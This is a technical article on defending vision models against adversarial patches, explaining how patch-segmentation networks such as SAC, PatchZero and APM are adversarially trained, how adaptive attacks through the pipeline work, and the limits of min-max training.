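# Self-adversarial training of patch segmentation networks

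## Adversarial patches and why a segmenter must itself be hardened

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) treat the model and a human annotator as two classifiers, and the alteration changes the model's label but not the human's.

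An adversarial patch is an adversarial example in which the attacker completely replaces the pixels in a small region they choose and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this with a printed sticker in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the image classifier VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the sticker on the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

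Most attacks before adversarial patches spread a faint change over the whole image. In a widely used test on CIFAR10, a collection of very small photographs, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lets the attacker change every pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. A patch attacker can usually change pixels by any amount, but only a limited number of them. The patch is easy to see, but an attacker can print it and stick it on a road sign or a shirt, which is hard to do with a faint change to every pixel. The survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues lists physical patch attacks on classifiers, traffic-sign recognition and person detectors.

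A patch can also cause errors well outside its own borders, such as making a detector miss a person in the opposite corner of the image. This is possible because object detectors use an object's surroundings as evidence about it, and the deeper layers of a network pool information from large areas of the image.

### Detecting the patch and removing it

Because a patch is confined to one region, a defender can try to find it and blank it out before the main model receives the image. *Segment and Complete* (SAC; Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), *Adversarial Pixel Masking* (APM; Chiang, Chan and Wu, 2021) and *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) use versions of this defence in which the patch-finding network is trained adversarially.

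The pipeline runs as follows. The image *x* enters a patch segmenter, a network that outputs, for every pixel, how likely that pixel is to belong to a patch. A threshold, typically 0.5, turns these probabilities into a binary mask *M*, with 1 for patch and 0 for everything else. The pipeline then computes

$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - M),$$

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so that masked pixels become black. The blanked image goes to the downstream model, which is the classifier or object detector that does the actual job. The versions differ in small ways. PatchZero fills the hole with the average colour of the dataset, and APM skips the threshold and multiplies the image by a soft mask with values between 0 and 1. In each case the defender can put the segmenter in front of a downstream model that somebody else has trained, and leave that model as it is.

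Classification tests score such a pipeline by accuracy. Detectors return boxes, each with a class label and a confidence, so the standard score for them is mean average precision (mAP), where higher is better. A predicted box counts as correct if its label is right and it overlaps a true box enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Average precision summarises, for one class, what fraction of the predicted boxes are correct as the detector finds more of the objects, and mAP is the mean over classes. The required overlap matters when comparing papers. Liu and colleagues set it at 0.5. Xu and colleagues report mAP both at 0.5 and averaged over stricter requirements, and their undefended detector scores 76.4% on clean images at 0.5 but 49.2% on the stricter average.

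Even a perfect segmenter cannot recover what the patch covered. The true-mask ceiling is the score the downstream model reaches when the patch is blanked out using its exact mask. On the ImageNet classification dataset, with patches covering 2% of the image, Xu and colleagues measured a ceiling of 81.4%, only 0.2 points below the score on clean images. In their detection test, with patches of 120 by 120 pixels, the ceiling was 43.0%, against 49.2% on clean images. A defence that scores 42% in that test has nearly solved the segmentation problem, even though it is about seven points below the clean score. The ceiling depends on the fill colour and the downstream model. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning the detector on images with random black blocks would improve its results on masked images, which would also raise the ceiling.

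### How an attacker optimises a patch

The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, write the patched image as

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \delta,$$

where *m* is 1 inside the patch region and 0 outside, and *δ* holds the patch's pixel values, each between 0 and 1. The attacker starts from random values and repeats one update:

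$$\delta^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\delta^{t} + \alpha \, m \odot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta} L(\tilde{x}^{t})\right)\right).$$

Here *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. Its gradient gives, for each patch pixel, the direction in which a small change would increase the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign of that gradient, moves every patch pixel by the same small step *α*, and clips any value that has left the range 0 to 1. (Despite the name, the attacker is climbing. PGD descends on the negative of the loss.)

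Liu and colleagues use 200 steps of size 0.01, which can move a pixel by up to 2.0 in total, twice its full range. Any colour can reach any other within 100 steps, so the number of steps doesn't restrict which patches the attack could produce.

Still, 200 steps may not be enough to find the worst patch. Rao and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 classifier on randomly placed patches, and its error under attack rose from 18.1% after 100 steps to 57.2% after 1,000. The search over patch contents is hard, and an attack that stops early can make a model look much more robust than it is.

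Brown and colleagues' sticker had to work in any scene, whereas the PGD attacks in this literature mostly tailor a patch to one image and one location. Tailoring the patch makes the attacker's problem easier, so these attacks test a defense more severely.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines the white-box setting as one in which the attacker has full access to the network, including its weights, and to the defence. A downstream-only attack uses gradients from the downstream model and ignores the segmenter. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Against a detect-and-remove defence, this is usually a pipeline attack, which uses gradients through the segmenter and the downstream model together. A pipeline attack can therefore optimise a patch to both evade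 the segmenter and fool the downstream detector.

The threshold hinders this because its output jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point and is flat everywhere else. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD has no information about how to change the mask. Athalye and colleagues handle such steps with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker keeps the threshold in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth function of similar shape only when computing gradients. The straight-through estimator is the special case where the replacement is the identity, so the gradient passes through the step unchanged. Liu and colleagues attack SAC's threshold with the straight-through estimator, and Xu and colleagues use a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve.

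It matters which part of the defense an attack replaces with a stand-in. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the identity often works well as a substitute for an entire denoising step, since a denoiser returns nearly the image it received. A working patch remover changes the patch pixels completely, so the identity would approximate it poorly. An attack that replaces only the threshold still gets useful gradients from the segmenter.

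There is good reason to insist on these attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, all of which their developers had called robust in the white-box setting. Seven relied on missing or misleading gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. A network that is placed in front of a detector and contains a hard threshold may have the same weakness.

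### Why a fixed set of patches is not enough

The obvious way to train a patch segmenter is to generate a large set of patched images once and train the network to mark the patches. Liu and colleagues begin this way, attacking an undefended detector to produce 55,000 patched images, keeping 5,000 for validation and training the segmenter on the rest. They say this gives the segmenter prior knowledge about "how adversarial patches look like".

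These patches were made by an attack that did not have to evade a segmenter. They look alike, typically dense and noisy, and the segmenter learns to recognise that look. An attacker who has the segmenter's weights can then use PGD to find patches that still fool the detector but lack the features the segmenter relies on. When Liu and colleagues ran such an attack on COCO, a standard detection dataset, the detector scored about four mAP points higher with a segmenter trained only on fixed patches than with no defence.

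Other observations fit this account, because in each the attacker moves away from the appearance that the defender expected. Xu and colleagues found that patches from downstream-only attacks looked very different from those produced by pipeline attacks. During a pipeline attack, the patch starts with the familiar pattern and gradually becomes more granular. Chiang and colleagues tested an older defence that searches for regions of high-frequency noise, and it missed patches that they had optimised to be smooth.

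### Min-max training and what changes for a segmenter

Classifiers had the same problem earlier, and the standard remedy is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack that searches, for each image *x* with correct label *y*, for the allowed perturbation *δ* that most increases the loss of a model with weights *θ*. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current weights and then updates them, so the attack changes as the model does.

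If the inner maximum were exact, a low training loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation of the training images could raise the loss much. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the model's robustness on those images is an empirical claim that a better attack can overturn. The quality of the inner attack also affects what the model learns. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a one-step attack and a large perturbation budget, the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. A segmenter trained on a fixed set of patches fails in much the same way, by overfitting to those patches.

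Self-adversarial training applies the min-max idea to the patch segmenter. The trainer repeatedly optimises patches against the segmenter's current weights and trains the segmenter on them. The basic design keeps the downstream model frozen, although Chiang and colleagues relax this in one experiment. Methods also differ in what the inner attack targets, which is the segmenter's own mask in SAC and the output of the whole pipeline in APM and the later stage of PatchZero.

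Adversarial training often lowers a model's accuracy on clean images. Freezing the downstream model avoids this loss on any image that the segmenter leaves untouched, because the model behaves exactly as before. But the frozen model is also as vulnerable as before to any patch pixels the mask misses, so all the robustness has to come from the mask. In Xu and colleagues' satellite-image test, the segmenter missed only about 1% of patch pixels under pipeline attack, mostly at the border, but even those had some effect on accuracy.

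A network placed in front of a detector might merely hide the detector's gradients, like the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. Chiang and colleagues argue that their segmenter must remove the patch, because their inner attack has access to both sets of weights throughout training and the segmenter would gain nothing by hiding gradients from it. This is a fair argument about what the training rewards, but whether a given segmenter has learned to remove patches still has to be tested.

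### From classifiers to segmenters

The first attempts to use adversarial training against patches hardened the classifier itself. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) showed that training on faint whole-image perturbations gave little protection against such attacks. Face-recognition models trained this way fell below 40% accuracy under strong attacks with adversarial spectacle frames. They instead trained on images containing adversarial rectangles. To make each one, they slid a plain grey rectangle over the image to find the most harmful position, then ran PGD inside it. The resulting classifier stayed above 90% accuracy on stop signs carrying adversarial stickers.

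Rao and colleagues followed in May 2020 with an attack that optimises the patch's position and content together, moving it a few pixels whenever that increases the loss. They trained on half clean and half patched images and found no loss of clean accuracy. With full position search, the error on clean CIFAR10 images was 8.8%, against 9.7% for normal training. Adversarial training against patches therefore need not reduce clean accuracy, at least on small images. It seems to do more harm to detectors. Liu and colleagues' detector fell from 49.0% to 40.2% mAP on clean COCO images after adversarial training, though they say that longer training or better tuning, for which they lacked the resources, might have helped.

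In 2021, researchers turned to finding the patch. Liu and colleagues describe Ad-YOLO as adding a "patch" class to the detector YOLOv2, so that one network detects both patches and the objects of interest. APM, which appeared in October 2021, instead finds patches with a separate network in front of a pre-trained detector. SAC followed in December 2021 with a rule for completing partial masks. In July 2022, PatchZero extended the approach to image and video classification as well as detection.

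All three report large gains over an undefended model, but part of any such gain would come from having a segmenter at all. How much does the adversarial step add, particularly against attackers who optimize for longer or know more than the one in the training loop? How much computing time does it take, and how many clean pixels does it cause the segmenter to blank by mistake?

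## Training on patches that fool the segmenter's own mask

After training SAC's patch segmenter on fixed patches, Liu and colleagues continue with self-adversarial training. The new patches come from a mask-loss attack, which maximises the error of the segmenter's mask and ignores the object detector. This keeps the training simple and light on compute, but the segmenter trains on patches that might be useless to a real attacker.

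### Pre-training on fixed patches

The segmenter is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse summary and then expands it back to full resolution. Each output pixel therefore depends on both fine detail and wide context. SAC's U-Net is small, with 16 filters in its first layer. The 55,000 fixed images each contain one 100×100 patch, which Liu and colleagues made by attacking Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector. During training, they crop the images to squares and resize them to 500×500 pixels.

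They placed the patches themselves, so they know the correct mask *M* exactly. The loss is binary cross-entropy, summed over all pixels:

$$L_{\mathrm{BCE}}(\hat{M}, M) = -\sum_{i,j} \left[ M_{ij} \log \hat{M}_{ij} + (1 - M_{ij}) \log (1 - \hat{M}_{ij}) \right].$$

Here $\hat{M}_{ij}$ is the segmenter's output at one pixel, between 0 and 1. A patch pixel contributes $-\log \hat{M}_{ij}$, which is small when the output is near 1. Any other pixel contributes $-\log(1 - \hat{M}_{ij})$, which is small when the output is near 0.

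Liu and colleagues swap each patched image for its clean original with 30% probability to preserve performance on clean images. A segmenter trained only on patched images could learn to mark part of every image as a patch. They train for five epochs (passes through the training images) and cut the learning rate tenfold when two validation checks show no improvement.

Suppose a 100×100 patch covers 4% of a 500×500 image, and the segmenter outputs 0.9 on every patch pixel. The loss per patch pixel is −ln 0.9 = 0.105. If an attacker changes the patch so that the output falls to 0.3, the loss per patch pixel rises to −ln 0.3 = 1.204, more than eleven times as much. The output is now below the 0.5 threshold on every patch pixel, so the mask vanishes and the detector receives the whole patch.

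### The self-adversarial loop

Self-adversarial training makes this attack part of the training. For an image *x* and a patch location *l*, the inner attack looks for

$$\hat{P}(x,l) = \arg\max_{P} \; L_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(\mathrm{PS}_\theta(A(x,l,P)),\, M_l\big),$$

where $A(x,l,P)$ is the image with patch *P* applied at *l*, $M_l$ is the mask of that location, and $\mathrm{PS}_\theta$ is the patch segmenter with weights *θ*. The patch may take any valid pixel values. The outer problem is to choose the weights that minimise

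$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(\mathrm{PS}_\theta(x), \mathbf{0}\big) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{x,l}\, L_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(\mathrm{PS}_\theta(A(x,l,\hat{P}(x,l))),\, M_l\big).$$

The symbol **0** is the all-zero mask, which is the correct answer for a clean image. Liu and colleagues set *λ* to 0.3, which gives clean images the same share as in pre-training. The loop runs as follows:

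1. Take a batch of clean training images and choose a random patch location in each. The location determines the correct mask.
2. Hold the segmenter's weights fixed and run 200 PGD steps of size 0.01 on the patch pixels, to increase the cross-entropy between the segmenter's output and the correct mask.
3. Run the segmenter on the clean images and on the patched ones, and add the two losses with weights 0.3 and 0.7.
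4. Update the segmenter's weights to reduce this sum.
5. Go on to the next batch and optimise new patches against the updated weights.

Liu and colleagues do this for one epoch. The second step takes almost all the computation, because each weight update comes after 200 gradient calculations for the patches.

The loop depends on the pre-training. A segmenter with random weights cannot yet recognize patches, and its gradients would be close to noise. Xu and colleagues describe this problem for PatchZero and also pre-train on fixed attacks before letting the attacker use the segmenter's gradients.

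### No object labels and no detector in the loop

Liu and colleagues give three reasons for training the segmenter on patches that attack its mask rather than on fresh patches from continued attacks on the detector.

The loop needs no object labels. An attack on a detector maximises the detector's loss, and computing that loss requires the true class and box of every object in the image. The mask-loss attack needs only the location of the patch, which the trainer chose. The loop can therefore use any photographs, including unlabelled ones from the camera that the defence is meant to protect. The pre-training did need labels, because Liu and colleagues made those 55,000 images by attacking a detector with labelled data.

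The loop also doesn't use the detector, so one segmenter can serve several detectors. Liu and colleagues tested this by putting the same segmenter, without retraining it, in front of SSD, which predicts boxes in a single pass, whereas Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them. On clean COCO images, SSD scored 44.5 mAP alone and 44.4 with SAC. Under PGD with 100×100 patches, it scored 38.8 with SAC. Under MIM, a variant of PGD with momentum, it scored 10.4 alone and 38.5 with SAC.

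This is good evidence that the segmenter transfers. SSD lost 5.6 points under PGD, similar to the four to five points that Faster R-CNN with SAC lost at the same patch size, depending on the attack. The test was fairly easy, though, because both detectors were trained on COCO. The segmenter also depends partly on Faster R-CNN, whose weaknesses shaped every patch in the pre-training set.

The last reason is that the U-Net is much smaller than the detector, so each of the 200 steps takes less compute than a step through Faster R-CNN would. The full epoch on COCO takes about eight hours on ten GPUs.

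### What an exact inner attack would guarantee

There is a formal argument for training on patches that may not harm the detector. Each pixel on the wrong side of the 0.5 threshold adds at least −ln 0.5 = 0.693 to the summed loss. So if the worst possible patch produced a loss of 693, no patch of that size and location could cause more than 1,000 mask errors in that image. The bound would cover patches that hide objects, patches that invent them, and patches against detectors that don't exist yet, because the inner attack can produce any of these. A few errors would also be tolerable, since SAC's shape completion can enlarge a partial mask to cover the whole patch.

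An exact inner attack would give a classifier the same kind of guarantee, but a segmenter cannot get this guarantee even in principle. The patch may take any pixel values, including those already in the image, in which case the patched image is identical to the clean one. The clean half of the objective then pushes the segmenter's output at those pixels towards 0, while the patched half pushes the same output towards 1.

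If a segmenter leaves a clean image unmasked, its outputs there are at most 0.5. Labeling any 100×100 square of that image as a patch then gives a loss of at least 10,000 × ln 2, or about 6,931. The resulting bound on the number of errors is at least 10,000, which is uninformative because the patch has only 10,000 pixels. The segmenter can get below this loss only by masking parts of clean images. An attacker would have no reason to use such a patch, since it leaves the image unchanged.

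So the method depends on PGD failing to find the worst case. PGD does seem to fail, since SAC lowered SSD's clean score by only 0.1. But milder versions of the conflict are possible. A patch that resembles a blank wall or sky is hard to segment and probably harmless, and a segmenter that trains on many such patches may start to mask real walls and skies. A stronger inner attack could make this worse, which is odd for adversarial training.

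Liu and colleagues see the generality as an advantage, and say that the training strengthens the segmenter to detect any "patch-like" area. The claim has some merit, because all the pre-training patches come from one attack on one detector, and the loop adds patches from a different source that keep changing as the segmenter improves. But PGD against the segmenter produces only some of the patches that an attacker might use. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty of defending against natural-looking patches to their data distribution rather than to high frequencies, which suggests that what counts as patch-like still depends heavily on the training patches.

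### A higher loss can leave more of the mask intact

A second difficulty is that the inner attack maximises cross-entropy, while the defence depends on which pixels fall below the threshold. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that maximising a surrogate loss instead of the classification error undermines adversarial training for classifiers. With 100 classes, a classifier that gives the correct class just over 1% and every other class about the same is still right, but its loss is about 4.6. A classifier that gives the correct class just under 50% and a wrong class just over 50% is wrong, but its loss is only about 0.69. An attacker maximising cross-entropy would therefore choose the first case, which contains no error. Robey and colleagues conclude that training on such attacks does not guarantee any improvement in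 robustness.

Their example needs at least three classes. A patch segmenter has only two, patch and background, so a pixel is wrong exactly when its loss exceeds 0.693. For a single pixel, raising the loss and causing an error are therefore the same aim. The two aims can differ again when the attacker adds up the losses of many pixels, as the following invented cases show for a 10,000-pixel patch with the background held fixed.

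| Segmenter's output on the patch pixels | Summed loss on the patch | Patch pixels left unmasked |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.9 on all | 1,054 | 0 |
| 0.9 on nine tenths, 0.3 on one tenth | 2,152 | 1,000 |
| 0.45 on all | 7,985 | 10,000 |
| 0.3 on all | 12,040 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 on half, 0.01 on half | 23,553 | 5,000 |

The patch with the highest loss leaves half the mask intact. A patch that removes the whole mask by lowering every output to 0.45 has about a third of that loss.

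*SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in ordinary segmentation networks, which label each pixel as road, person, sky and so on. Pixels that are already wrong have large losses and come to dominate the gradient, although pushing them further achieves nothing, so the attack needs many steps to flip the rest. SegPGD splits the loss between correct and wrong pixels, and at the start counts only the correct ones. The weight on the wrong pixels then grows until the two groups count almost equally, because pixels that the attack ignores for too long tend to become correct again.

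When run for long enough, in this case 100 steps, Gu and colleagues' attack reduced an adversarially trained network's score on the usual overlap measure to nearly zero on the Cityscapes street-scene dataset. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) reports that the later CosPGD attack also gives less weight to pixels that are confidently wrong.

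SAC's inner attack uses the plain sum, so it shares this weakness. Its 200 steps partly compensate, since Gu and colleagues found that extra steps eventually flip the remaining pixels. The settings also differ, because Gu and colleagues make faint changes to a whole image, while SAC's attacker completely controls a small square. Reweighting the pixels would be an easy change to SAC's loop and might give harder training patches for the same number of steps.

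The sum includes the 240,000 background pixels, so a patch can also score well by making the segmenter mark clean areas around it. Training on such patches is probably useful, because an attacker who can get the segmenter to blank out a pedestrian doesn't need to fool the detector.

### PGD finds one local maximum at a time

Even with a perfect loss, PGD would find only a local maximum, meaning a patch whose loss no small change can increase. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on small images of digits and on small photographs, from 100,000 random starting points each, and found many distinct maxima with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not find much higher ones.

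That evidence transfers poorly to patches. Mądry and colleagues used faint perturbations, while a 100×100 colour patch has 30,000 values the attacker can set freely. Rao and colleagues found that their patch-trained classifier's error tripled when the attack ran for longer, which would not happen if PGD quickly reached maxima that were all about equally bad. Patches with similar losses can also differ. The maxima that Mądry and colleagues found were about as far apart as random points, so a segmenter that learns to mark the patch at one maximum may learn little about the patches at others.

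The weight update has a subtler problem. Mądry and colleagues justified it with Danskin's theorem, a classical result about the slope of a worst-case function. They inferred that a gradient step computed on a worst-case example also reduces the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step increases that loss at any learning rate.

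*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that there can be several worst cases at once, and the best direction for a weight update depends on all of them. Suppose a speckled patch and a smooth patch fool the segmenter equally well. PGD finds the speckled one, and the trainer updates the weights to detect it. If that update makes the smooth patch harder to detect, the worst case is now worse than before.

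Latorre and colleagues propose a method that takes several worst cases into account, and on CIFAR10 it gained robustness faster early in training. They acknowledge that ordinary PGD training still performs better on networks with certain common components, and that current theory can't explain why. The counterexample therefore shows that the loop isn't guaranteed to make progress, but it's weak evidence that the loop fails. Liu and colleagues found in an ablation on COCO that the loop raised the segmenter's score under pipeline attack from 18.7 to 40.5 mAP. They report that SAC very rarely misses a patch completely, and suggest longer self-adversarial training as one way to reduce such failures.

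### The compromise a real attacker makes

The most practical objection is that the mask-loss attack only has to fool the segmenter, while a real attacker must also fool the detector. To defeat the pipeline, a patch must keep some of its pixels out of the mask, and those pixels must still disrupt the detector. These aims can conflict, since the textures that disrupt a detector most may be the ones that a segmenter finds most easily, so a real attacker has to compromise between them.

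The patch in the table with one tenth of its pixels at 0.3 has less than a tenth of the highest loss in the table, so a mask-loss attack that reached it would continue towards a patch that is harder to segment. But its 1,000 unmasked pixels cover the same area as a patch of about 32×32, which may well be enough for the patch to work if the attacker has put the disruptive texture there. Even 1% of missed pixels had some effect in Xu and colleagues' satellite-image test.

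SAC's segmenter may still handle such patches because it trained on harder ones, but the objective doesn't ensure this. An inner attack that includes the detector would search directly for these compromises. It would also avoid the conflict over clean images, because an attacker gains nothing by restoring the original pixels and producing a clean image.

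## Training on patches optimised through the whole pipeline

PatchZero and APM both include the downstream model in the inner attack, so their training patches have to fool both networks. This also ties training to one downstream model and requires labelled images. The two methods differ most in how the segmenter learns from the patches. PatchZero trains it to reproduce the true mask, while APM trains it to reduce the detector's error and never uses the true mask.

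### PatchZero's segmenter

Xu and colleagues use PSPNet, a segmentation network that pools its features over regions of several sizes before labelling each pixel. They build it on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and start from weights trained on ImageNet. They keep PSPNet's usual loss, which has a main cross-entropy term and two auxiliary terms. Half of the training images are clean, and the other half have a patch of random size in a random place.

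PatchZero's segmenter, PSPNet, is large for this job. With ResNet-50 as the downstream classifier, the pipeline has 72.2 million parameters, only 25.5 million of them in the classifier. Liu and colleagues left the detector out of SAC's inner attack partly because it was much bigger than their segmenter. In PatchZero the segmenter is the bigger network, so leaving out the classifier would probably save much less.

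Let *p* be the segmenter's output and *M* the binary mask that a threshold of 0.5 makes from it. PatchZero then computes

$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - M) + \mu M,$$

where *μ* is the mean pixel value of the dataset. Image networks usually subtract this mean from their input, so the filled region reaches the classifier as zeros, which explains the method's name.

The segmenter sometimes misses pixels at the border of a patch, so Xu and colleagues enlarge the mask by a few pixels in every direction before filling it. Enlarging a 120×120 mask by three pixels on each side, for example, would blank 1,476 extra pixels, about 10% of the patch's area. Unlike SAC's shape completion, this works for any patch shape. But it only repairs thin gaps, so if the mask missed half of a patch, that half would stay visible.

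### Why PatchZero trains in two stages

In stage 1, Xu and colleagues make patches with a downstream-only attack and train the segmenter to mark them. When the segmenter starts to converge on these patches, they switch to stage 2, where each training step runs a pipeline attack against the current weights and trains the segmenter on the result.

Xu and colleagues run this attack with BPDA, using a sigmoid *σ* as the stand-in for the 0.5 threshold. For an image with one colour channel, the gradient for pixel *j* is then

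$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} \approx (1 - M_j)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{x}_j} + \sum_i (\mu - x_i)\,\sigma'(p_i)\,\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{x}_i}.$$

The term before the sum is the effect of changing a pixel that reaches the downstream model, so it is zero for every masked pixel. The sum is the effect of changing pixel *j* to move the mask, for instance to uncover part of the patch. A downstream-only attack computes the gradient as if *M* were zero everywhere and there were no sum. Once the segmenter masks a whole patch, only the sum gives the attacker a gradient for improving it.

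The sum depends on the segmenter's gradients, $\partial p_i/\partial x_j$, which are close to random early in training. PGD keeps only the sign of the sum, so enough noise will push many pixels the wrong way. Early in training, the mask also covers pixels more or less arbitrarily, which removes the useful term at those pixels. The resulting patches would be poor attacks on both networks, and the segmenter would learn little from them. Stage 1 makes the segmenter's gradients informative before the attacker uses them.

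This plausibly explains why stage 1 helps. Xu and colleagues say that the two-stage scheme greatly accelerates training and improves robustness, but they don't report a run without stage 1 for comparison.

Evidence from other defences supports the case for stage 2. *RADAP* (2023), which describes a patch defence for face recognition, reports that its segmenter efficiently finds patches designed without accounting for it. But a BPDA attack exposed a critical vulnerability when the defence relied on the segmenter alone.

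Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* that placing a network in front of a classifier can make the classifier less robust. They tested denoisers, networks that try to restore the clean image, against faint changes to whole CIFAR10 images. One adversarially trained classifier scored 43.3% under PGD by itself, but between 7.9% and 27.4% with one of three earlier denoisers in front of it and an attacker who used the gradients of both networks. None of those denoisers had been trained against attacks on the denoiser itself.

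Zhou and colleagues then retrained two of the denoisers on attacks optimised through both networks. Accuracy improved considerably but did not fully recover. Their own method, which adds loss terms aimed at the denoiser's weaknesses, reached 41.7%, still slightly below the classifier alone. Patch removal is an easier setting, because an undefended model is already close to failure and a correct mask removes the attack completely. Even so, the experiment supports training against the pipeline attack, though such training may not be enough.

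### Whether the race settles down

In stage 2, the segmenter and the attacker keep responding to each other. Xu and colleagues note that one might expect the attacker to win, since it moves last. After training ends, the segmenter's weights are fixed, and the attacker can optimise against them indefinitely.

The patches also keep changing, and the change differs by task. In Xu and colleagues' examples, pipeline patches are more colourful than downstream-only ones in classification and more structured in detection, and in video a denser pattern replaces a grid-like one. The segmenter therefore can't just learn one new texture in stage 2. Xu and colleagues write that it is "not at all obvious" that the process should converge, and they credit the two-stage scheme for their segmenter's robustness. They observed this robustness in their own runs and give no argument that other runs would end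 the same way.

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, alternated between attack and training in a similar way, but slowly enough to inspect each round. They optimised patches that hide people from the detector YOLOv10, retrained the detector on images containing those patches, and then optimised new patches against the retrained detector. They did five rounds of retraining and used no segmenter.

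In one version, each detector trained only on three patches from the latest round. It partly forgot the previous round's patches, doing worse against them than its predecessor had. Bayer and colleagues eliminated this forgetting by including the patches from all earlier rounds. Against new patches, however, the retrained detectors recovered only part of the accuracy they had with plain grey squares in place of the patches. Bayer and colleagues leave open whether repeated rounds of attack and retraining converge.

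PatchZero's stage 2 also trains on only the latest patches, so the segmenter could forget in the same way. Forgetting is less likely here because PatchZero makes a new patch for every attacked image at every step, whereas Bayer and colleagues' detectors saw one or three new patches per round. The segmenter also changes only slightly from one batch of patches to the next. Storing some old patches and mixing them into later batches would be a low-overhead precaution, and it would help in SAC and APM too.

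Bayer and colleagues also describe curriculum adversarial training, an older method for classifiers that raises attack strength step by step up to a set limit. This method reduces overfitting to the training attack. PatchZero's two stages resemble a two-level curriculum in which the attacker gains access to the segmenter at the second level.

### APM's objective and algorithm

Chiang and colleagues call their segmenter MaskNet. It is a U-Net, like SAC's, and its output *g* is close to 1 for pixels to keep and close to 0 for pixels to remove, the reverse of *M*. The training objective is

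$$\min_{\xi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in T} L\big( f(\tilde{x} \odot g(\tilde{x}; \xi); \theta), y \big) \right].$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the image with patch *δ* applied, *f* is the detector with weights *θ*, and *ξ* stands for MaskNet's weights. The label *y* gives the true classes and boxes. *T* is the threat model, which fixes the number, sizes and positions of the patches. Ordinary training changes only *ξ*.

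Each training step follows what the paper calls Algorithm 1:

1. Place initial patches on the training images as the threat model prescribes.
2. Run the patched images through MaskNet and the detector, and take one PGD step on the patch pixels using gradients through both networks.
3. Repeat the second step until it has run *N* times.
4. Compute the detection loss on the final patched images and take one gradient step on MaskNet's weights to reduce it.

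Chiang and colleagues set *N* to 10 on COCO and 30 on INRIA, a small dataset of photographs of people. On COCO they place one 80×80 patch at a random position. On INRIA they put a patch on every person the detector finds, with sides equal to 80% of the shorter side of the person's box.

### What the inner attack computes

The supplement to the paper replaces the general inner maximum with a specific objective for YOLO, the detector in most of the experiments. YOLO divides the image into grid cells and considers several default box shapes, called anchors, in each cell. For every anchor it predicts an objectness score *o*, which measures how likely the box is to contain any object, and a score *s* for each class. The attacker solves

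$$\arg\min_{\delta \in T} \; \sum_{k,a,c} o_{k,a} \, s_{k,a,c} + \lambda R(\delta),$$

where *k* runs over cells, *a* over anchors and *c* over classes. The term *R* can penalise rough patches, and *λ* sets its weight.

An anchor with an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" score of 0.8 contributes 0.72 to the sum. The attacker can reduce this to 0.24 by lowering the objectness to 0.3 or the class score to about 0.27. Because the two scores are multiplied, PGD can attack whichever is easier to move. For the RetinaNet detector, which has no separate objectness score, Chiang and colleagues use the class scores alone.

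They write that this objective prepares MaskNet for patches that hide objects, invent them or change their labels. But the objective as written only lowers scores, and a patch that invents an object has to raise one. Their main experiments train and test on hiding attacks, so they don't show that one objective works for all three kinds of patch.

In one experiment, Chiang and colleagues vary the smoothness term by setting *λ* randomly to 0 or 0.01 at each training step, so MaskNet trains on both rough and smooth patches. This variety matters because a segmenter trained only on high-frequency noise might rely on that noise to detect patches.

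### A soft mask gives exact gradients

MaskNet ends in a logistic function, and APM multiplies the image by MaskNet's output without thresholding it. Every operation is smooth, so the attacker can compute exact gradients instead of approximating them. The logistic function flattens out as its output nears 0 or 1, which can make the gradients very small. PGD uses only the signs of the gradients, so it can still use small ones unless the computer rounds them to zero.

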